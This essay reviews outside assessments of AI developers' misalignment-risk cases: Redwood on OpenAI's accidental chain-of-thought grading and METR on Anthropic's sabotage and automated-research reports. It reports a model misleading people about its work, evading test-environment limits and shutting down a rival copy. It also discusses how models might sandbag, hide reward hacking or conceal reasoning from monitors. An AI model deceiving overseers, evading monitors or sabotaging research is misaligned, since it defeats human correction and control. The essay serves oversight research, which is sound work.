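Google DeepMind had also claimed that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, and described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the stealth tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

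How damaging these criticisms are depends on what Google DeepMind used the argument for. The reviewers could not establish whether it had informed the deployment decision or was exploratory research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if Google DeepMind meant it only as research. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

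### OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought

In 2026 OpenAI found that it had made a mistake in training several recent models. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, some of the programs that assigned the scores had access to the model's chain of thought. A model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and people who monitor that reasoning would then miss them. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect.

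OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis and discussed it with Redwood's staff. About a week later, Redwood published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI. OpenAI had shown that seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the scores. A measure of how well people can monitor the models had also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the mistake.

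Redwood's remaining doubt is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received lower scores only for those. The faulty scoring touched 1.5% of attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the problem would arise in 0.0015% of all attempts. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, and the general measure of monitoring would not change. Redwood finds it plausible that OpenAI's staff have read enough of the attempts to know this did not happen, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of misaligned goals, or other worrying content, at perhaps 3%.

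To narrow this down, a reader would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI reported experiments in which similar training did not change several properties of the chain of thought, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this persuasive for the properties OpenAI had tested, but those did not include rare admissions of bad intentions, and Redwood asked for new experiments on properties of that kind.

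Contact with the developer greatly affected both reviews. Google DeepMind's reviewers spent part of their four person-months working out for themselves how the model might cause harm and what system the argument covered. They write that with closer contact they could have sent the argument back early and asked for the missing material. Redwood also struggled at first to evaluate key claims, but OpenAI then added answers to its most important questions to the published analysis. Redwood's agreement still depends on some trust in OpenAI. It writes that the analysis looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the undisclosed facts support it, but is "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure.

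## METR's reviews of Anthropic's misalignment risk reports

In the autumn of 2025, METR questioned Anthropic about the company's whole argument that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to act against Anthropic's intentions in a way that led to catastrophe. This was a broader subject than the one training mistake Redwood could question OpenAI about. Tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe in this sense, because a model with bad intentions would have a reason to behave well in them. Anthropic therefore combined test results with facts about how it had trained, monitored and used the model, many of which outsiders could get only from Anthropic. METR has since reviewed two more of the company's reports on this risk, and it had the least information for the latest review, which covered the most capable models.

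### Anthropic's case for Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the company might later have under its safety framework. They defined sabotage as actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The definition excludes harm that people do with a model's help, such as making a biological weapon. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible".

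METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine routes to harm that Anthropic considered. Four involve ordinary work at the company. The model could do safety research slightly worse than it can, sabotage particular safety projects, hide a flaw in computer code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data used to train later models. It could also leak material that damages Anthropic, copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. The other two routes are sabotage of research at other large AI developers and of decisions in major governments. For each route, Anthropic named the obstacles a model would face and estimated how strong they were.

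The company also made three general claims that, if true, lower the risk on every route:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

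A model with a dangerous goal would still have to carry out the sabotage and avoid notice, so the case could hold even if one claim failed. But the claims are not fully independent, because all three rest partly on how the model behaved in tests. The second and third also depend on whether its chain of thought accurately recorded its reasoning. If a model could behave differently in tests and leave its motives out of its chain of thought, several parts of the case would be weaker at once. METR's most serious objections concerned this possibility.

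METR accepted that if each of the nine routes adds little risk, the total risk is low. This holds only if the nine include every important route. METR did not propose any others, but it thought Anthropic had viewed two of the nine too narrowly. For example, in assessing sabotage of safety research, Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil experiments or code, but a model could also slow the research by steering a team towards the wrong questions.

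### What METR asked for and received

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report, with its proposed redactions marked. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let it speak to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times before publishing them on 28 October.

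Anthropic also gave METR internal documents, including a review of the draft by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which let METR see what the company's in-house critics thought of the argument. It supplied the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached a higher autonomy threshold under its safety framework, and unredacted samples of data from its alignment assessment, which tests the model for bad behaviour.

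Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. METR had used a similar one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 earlier that year. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) credits that evaluation with inspiring METR to extend its risk assessments across the industry. Evaluators need a checklist like this because the meaning of test results depends on facts that the tests don't reveal. For example, if the developer has trained the model in a way that suppresses a dangerous skill, a low score on that skill shows very little.

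The version for Anthropic had ten assumptions. Several were meant to prevent underestimating what the model could do. Anthropic had to say whether any training had silently reduced a relevant capability, whether the model had surprising features METR did not know about, such as a notepad shared by many copies, and whether METR's access was good enough to get close to the best performance Anthropic had seen. Another assumption was that the model did too little hidden computation between one visible piece of text and the next to reason about complex matters there. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that the model had never deliberately underperformed in tests (sandbagging) during training, and that it had run monitoring that should have caught this.

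The most detailed assumption concerns the chain of thought and has four parts. The first is that METR and Anthropic's monitors see the model's reasoning unaltered and unsummarised. METR also wanted confirmation that Anthropic had not trained the reasoning to look clear or to win human approval, that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour, and that the reasoning was no less legible or faithful than that of other models.

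A checklist requires someone at the company to look up particular facts and commit to an answer. But many of the assumptions concern only what the company knows, so a developer that has never looked for a reason to distrust its tests can truthfully answer that it knows of none. Readers also have less information than METR, which published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and asked to interview employees who had not read them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR privately contact both the volunteers and other employees. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. This is weak confirmation, because one employee is unlikely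 to know about everything on the list. An arrangement for private interviews may still discourage a company from giving answers that its staff know to be false.

METR then asked for more detail on five matters:

- On the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, the company supplied evidence. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of transcripts of model misbehaviour, but decided after consulting Anthropic's researchers that the transcripts did not match the behaviour the monitors looked for.
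- Early versions of Opus 4 had sometimes taken on a "deceptive AI persona". Anthropic provided evidence about this and about how it had dealt with it.
- Anthropic had estimated how much more effective compute went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods.) It explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.
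- METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety framework related to sabotage.
- METR also asked how far training might have made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

### A wrong answer about the chain of thought

Anthropic initially answered in the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information about the problem in its system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

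The correction mattered because of how Anthropic defended its claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Opus 4 had done badly when told to deceive, but it might have underperformed on purpose. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because the model would have needed a motive to do so, and would have had to keep nearly every sign of that motive out of its behaviour and reasoning wherever else people or programs monitored it. It would also have had to work out this strategy without writing any of it down, which Anthropic doubted such an unreliable model could do.

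This defence assumes that a model's plans normally show up in its chain of thought. But pressure on the chain of thought, like OpenAI's accidental grading, could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. A clean chain of thought would then be weaker evidence that the model has no hidden motive.

The pressure on the chain of thought also affected Anthropic's argument about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the reward hacks it caught, which might have taught the model either to stop cheating or to cheat more discreetly. Anthropic pointed out that the hacks caught in the model's code and the mentions of hacking caught in its chain of thought had declined at the same rate, and argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR replied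 that nobody knows how the two rates should compare in a model that is learning to hide, and that the pressure on the chain of thought was a reason to take the possibility of hidden cheating more seriously.

Testing probably would not have revealed the mistake in Anthropic's first answer. A model that has learned to leave out bad thoughts can look just like one that never had any, and the information about training was in Anthropic's records. METR found the problem by asking a specific question and then asking for the details behind the answer. It asked for such details on only a few of the checklist's subjects, so the answers it didn't pursue could contain similar errors.

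### Which redactions METR accepted

Anthropic removed some material before publishing the report, and asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed. METR applied four tests:

- Scope is the amount and kind of material that the company removed.
- Justification is whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance is whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
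- Materiality is whether any missing passage bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers can tell that nothing else was removed. METR agreed that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse the models. It judged that publishing any of them would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done some harm.

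METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. In response, Anthropic said in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of the difference between the two Opus models. METR considered these the only redactions that affected its assessment. Its agreement that the report's conclusion also applies to Opus 4.1 therefore relies partly on information that readers don't have.

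These tests help readers judge what Anthropic redacted from the risk report, but they do not cover the rest of METR's private evidence. The checklist answers and the interview were never part of the report, and they could matter more than the redacted passages. METR partly makes up for this by trying to indicate where private evidence influenced its conclusions. In its objection about hidden reasoning, for instance, METR discloses that, according to Anthropic's unpublished answers, there had been training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, though only "to a limited extent".

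### Ratings and revisions

METR rated 16 claims on analytical rigour, adequacy of information, and whether METR agrees with them. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is suitably confident in it. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. When deciding whether it agrees with a claim, METR can use evidence from outside the report. Because the ratings are separate, METR can say that a claim is probably true even though Anthropic has argued for it badly.

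METR also graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not, in METR's view, affect the main conclusion. A critical issue probably would affect it. METR rates a claim's rigour or information "sufficient" if it has at most minor issues, "non-critical" if its worst issue is significant, and "critical" if it has a critical issue.

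No claim received a "critical" rating. METR fully agreed with 11 of the 16 claims and found no significant issues in them. The table shows the five claims with significant issues, plus the claim about complex tasks.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
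| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| Poisoning later models' training data adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

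METR rejected some of Anthropic's arguments even for claims it fully agreed with. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's susceptibility to trick prompts as a sign that the model could not manage complex work. METR thought this barely relevant, because a model that is easy to fool may still be very capable. METR also considered it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. It doubted that this would matter for sabotage, because the method is impractical and sabotage would require far more ability than an hour-long task does.

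Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would give a seemingly weak model less work and therefore fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a patient model might gain by misleading researchers about how fast capabilities were growing and waiting for a better opportunity.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new, so METR dropped more than 11 of its original objections. Anthropic dealt with many by changing the report and with others in conversations or private messages that readers cannot see. METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and it found the company's proposed steps for future models promising.

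The fall from 23 issues to 12 suggests that outside criticism improved the report. METR's favourable final ratings apply to a document that METR had helped to improve, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic reasoned on its own. An evaluator assessing the company's internal process should also publish its ratings of the first draft.

The grades also depend on the model's capabilities, because METR grades each issue by its effect on the report's conclusion. METR called the reward-hacking scenario one of the most concrete accounts of how Opus 4 could be broadly misaligned and unexpectedly good at hiding it. It still graded its objection minor, noting that the model's limited capabilities were strong evidence against the danger. The same gap in the evidence could warrant a more severe grade in a review of a more capable model.

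### Misalignment without written reasoning

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what Opus 4 could do without reasoning in writing. Anthropic relied on its alignment assessment to show that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals. It recognised that such tests could be unreliable if the model knew it was being evaluated, but thought it could largely rule this out, which METR considered overconfident.

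Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covers complex tasks, such as secretly ruining an experiment, but noticing a test and behaving well in it may be much simpler. METR suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this without any reasoning in the chain of thought, much as a driver slows down at the sight of a police car without thinking. A model could also learn to keep quiet about a bad goal in this way, and any pressure on the chain of thought would make this more likely. METR called such reasoning "instinctual" and concluded that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of it without this being obvious from Anthropic's evaluations.

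Anthropic's experiments with deliberately flawed models did little to answer this objection. Researchers trained models to have hidden faults and checked whether human or AI auditors could find them. The auditors succeeded, but the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, and some auditors could see the training data. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch a much rarer or subtler fault.

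METR still considered this kind of hidden misalignment unlikely in Opus 4, and said that the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion. It cited experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Experience with previous models is the weaker reason, because if developers and evaluators studied those models with similar tests, they could have missed the same kind of misalignment. Limited capability is better evidence because a model that instinctively hides a bad goal may still be unable to act on it. Long and complicated sabotage would require more reliability than Opus 4 had, and the model would probably have to reason in writing, where monitors could see it.

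This reassurance is weaker for simple sabotage. METR's third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for some routes, mainly sabotaging particular safety research and poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR noted that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were none. METR still agreed that both routes added little risk, but it does not explain in detail how it reached that conclusion without the missing information.

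The reassurance also weakens as models improve. METR warned that Anthropic would need harder and more realistic thresholds to rule out long-horizon capabilities in future. It recommended that Anthropic develop ways to estimate the upper limit of the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

### Weeks of public use as evidence

Anthropic's next misalignment risk report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. Each review has an appendix explaining how it differs from the other.

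METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed the pilot review's plan, assessing information and rigour separately. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's main disagreement was again about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some misbehaviour by the model, which made it harder to be confident that it would have caught something worse.

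In its review of the revised version, METR agreed that the risk was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Public use is a sensible answer to worries about evaluation awareness. The public gives a model many kinds of work, most of which doesn't look like a test, so if a model behaved well only in tests, users would have many chances to see it misbehave. But most of Anthropic's nine routes involve work inside the company, which customers don't see. A model might also misbehave only rarely, or only when it has a better opportunity than an ordinary conversation offers.

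An absence of incidents also means little unless someone is looking for them. In its 2025 review, METR said Anthropic could make its arguments about not finding concerning incidents more convincing by putting more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and by sharing them with reviewers. This advice became more important once METR's own confidence depended partly on the absence of major incidents.

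Another limitation is that a reviewer can cite weeks of public use only after release, when the developer has already taken the risk. For a model that the developer uses only internally, this evidence does not exist.

### A higher rating and a lighter review

Anthropic's next report on misalignment risk, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

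The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* ("Mythos 5 stops at nothing, deceives humans, eliminates rivals"), attributed the new rating to the models' behaviour in evaluations. Mythos 5 had given misleading impressions of the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several copies of Claude competed in a shared workspace, it had shut down a rival. Anthropic had designed these controlled tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they don't show how often the model does this in normal work. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

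It is also hard to tell from METR's reviews how the two ratings differ. In the 2025 review, METR called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment, and gave no probability for either. Without a clearer scale, readers can't tell whether METR would have endorsed the higher rating or only agreed that the risk was small.

By August, Anthropic had also changed its argument. The new version begins with the claim about covert capabilities, whereas the case for Opus 4 began with the model's unreliability at complex tasks. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and distinguishes a severe fault that shows up everywhere from one that appears only in certain contexts. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of these kinds of misalignment. A separate claim concerns misalignment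 that someone deliberately built into a model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as a more formal case than the ones Anthropic made for the report's other two threats.

The more formal structure makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. Its four arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic considers such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them supports that conclusion to the extent that the arguments can fail separately. METR's objection to the case for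 Opus 4 suggests that they might fail together, because a model that recognises tests without writing out its reasoning could distort both the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models.

A review like the one in 2025 could have explored this by asking for the records behind each argument. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could examine the report's reasoning and check whether it was complete, but they could easily have missed a wrong statement about training, like the one in Anthropic's first checklist answer.

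The review also came too late to change the report. METR published it on 20 October, more than nine weeks after Anthropic published the report, whereas in 2025 the two appeared together after months of revision. In a one-line summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, probably of this review, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. If so, METR's criticism could help with the next report, but readers of the August report did not have it for the first two months.

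Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, that METR changed none of its conclusions, and that the company's comments led only to small changes in wording, clarity and method. In 2025 Anthropic had also checked METR's text before publication, but the two informally understood that the check was for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. A veto right makes published reviews harder to interpret even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

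METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and it expected different terms in future. It had much more access for its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers that section of the August report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for that review, beyond the report itself.

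## METR's reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that does research and development by itself as "very low". In May 2026, METR accepted that rating for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but it rejected the evidence Anthropic had given and had to look outside the report for enough support.

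### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic described three ways automated research could end badly. A government that got far ahead in AI could turn its lead into military power and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could use the technologies they had helped to invent. AI that improves AI could bring on many other risks very quickly. Anthropic thought this threat was the most likely to transform the world, though its staff had not agreed on a probability.

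Anthropic's case that the risk was still very low took up only about five pages. It depended entirely on the claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early sign for the other fields because it understands AI research best. Since the model could not do the work, Anthropic saw no need to discuss in this section how people used the model.

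Anthropic's tests no longer supported that claim well. Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems, but it was at or near the top score on most tasks in an internal set of AI research problems. In a second internal set, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had little confidence in this estimate. That left a staff survey as the main evidence.

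### The staff survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a greater than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, so the company included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

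Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Staff said it could not manage itself through a vague, week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs may explain some of this spread, but guesswork could also explain a good deal of it.

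At first, five of the 16 respondents had chosen something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who had said no. The company told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer, and rated the miscount a significant issue.

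### What 16 answers can show

METR also objected to the small sample, though it considered this a minor issue. Suppose that a share *p* of all comparable staff would answer yes. The probability that 16 people chosen at random all answer no is (1 − *p*)^16. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.17. So a survey of 16 with no yes answers is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view. The bound depends on how one counts the disputed answers:

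| How the answers are counted | Yes answers | 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who never directly answered | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Counting all five original answers as yes | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These bounds probably understate the survey's uncertainty, because Anthropic did not choose the 16 at random and colleagues influence one another's opinions. They also describe what staff believe rather than what the model can do. If 17% of staff thought the model could replace a researcher, they might all be wrong, or they might be right because they had worked with it most intensively.

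More respondents would narrow the bound, to about 1.9% if none of 160 people answered yes. This would not address METR's more serious objection, that the answer options were too coarse. Someone who put the probability at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen "Unlikely". If all 16 respondents had thought it was 45%, Anthropic could have published the same result. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

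### Wording, follow-up and calibration

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the next level up in its system of safeguards) and told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, and that the table's heading might lead them to understate what the model could do. It did not think it wrong to state the survey's purpose, and it rated this problem minor as well.

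A larger sample would not remove the effect of the wording. Suppose that 20% of staff would say yes to a neutral question, but the wording leads three quarters of them to say no, leaving 5% who say yes. A survey of 16 people would have a 44% chance of getting no yes answers. A survey of 1,600 would get about 80 and put the share at 5%, give or take a point, when the share under neutral wording is 20%. To find the error, Anthropic would have to give some of the staff a neutral version and compare the answers.

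The follow-up conversations create a similar problem, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied higher risk and so could correct misunderstandings in only one direction. If any of the other 11 had imagined a threshold that was too hard, nobody would have found out. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

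METR also doubted that people can accurately estimate AI's effects on their work, based on its randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools.

Such errors could push the result either way. METR's *Featured Research* describes another survey, in which 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts that the true gains are that large. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate in the same way, their answers would tend to overstate the risk. But the crucial question was what the model might do after three months of improvements, which people new to a model could easily underestimate.

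### Acceleration without full automation

METR's objection to the overall argument did not depend on the survey's flaws. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this made the risk low. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the general direction.

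Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry support the objection. They set a threshold at AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. In February the company judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but its argument addressed full automation. The survey question had the same weakness, since a model that cannot do a junior researcher's whole job may still help senior researchers get much more done.

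Anthropic assumed that automating AI research would pose risks earlier than automating other research. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the assumption, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### A correct conclusion and a reliable process

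METR trusted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that was not in the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, and it had early results from another test, MirrorCode. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately supplied further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

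The tests are the stronger evidence because they measured the model's work directly. The lack of public reports is less convincing for AI research, since a developer would probably be the first to automate it and might not disclose it. If METR had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic. It would then have asked for much more information, and might have rated some of the problems critical.

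Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but a process that correctly judges a safe model can still miss a dangerous one. A reassuring survey result is weaker evidence of safety if the survey would often give the same result for a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the survey, and the survey gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result then lowers the chance of danger to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 7%. If the survey gave that result for only 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to 0.6%. These figures are invented, but the coarse answers and one-sided follow-up suggest that Anthropic's survey was closer to the first case.

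The distinction matters most for the next model. Neither the February report nor METR's review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable. Anthropic's staff could have given similar answers to the same survey about a much more dangerous model, and before release Anthropic would not have had months of public use to check those answers against.

### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, one for Anthropic's report as it stood and one that anticipated revisions. METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one survey respondent had never directly answered. It also expected the company to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe scaffolding improvements. By omitting it, the report slightly overstated what staff had ruled out.

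Both changes make the result more accurate but don't improve the survey itself. In its 8 May post, METR recommended that readers use the original review, which still includes these two objections. For future surveys, it asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a clearer account of how long respondents had used the model. It also suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research.

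Anthropic could have vetoed the review, as it later could with METR's review of its case on misalignment. It did not veto the review or redact any of it, although METR's verdict on the evidence was unfavourable.

### Anthropic's new claim in August

By August Anthropic was making a different argument. It acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A claim about speed is closer to what METR had said was missing in February, but it is harder to support because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

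The rating is less clear. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the company's best task-based tests had saturated: models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. However, the February report used both "low" and "very low" for this risk, and its formal rating was "very low". If "low" is the formal rating in August, Anthropic now considers the risk higher.

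METR published its review of this section of the August report on 5 November (*Updates*, 2026). On the same day it published a longer report on an investigation inside Anthropic, and that report received most of the press attention. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited METR to look into the claim.

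### What METR's investigation found

METR had 11 weeks for the review, from mid-August to late October. Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that its evidence went far beyond a survey. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency, one of the measures METR had asked it in May to track. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

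METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

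Access to unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend.

Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and less from AI working alone. In May, METR had said that Anthropic's argument overlooked this kind of acceleration. In METR's later data, the pace changed in October 2025, four months before Anthropic described progress as fairly steady. Four months may have been too short to see the change, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the early acceleration. Still, Anthropic's low confidence in its February estimate was justified.

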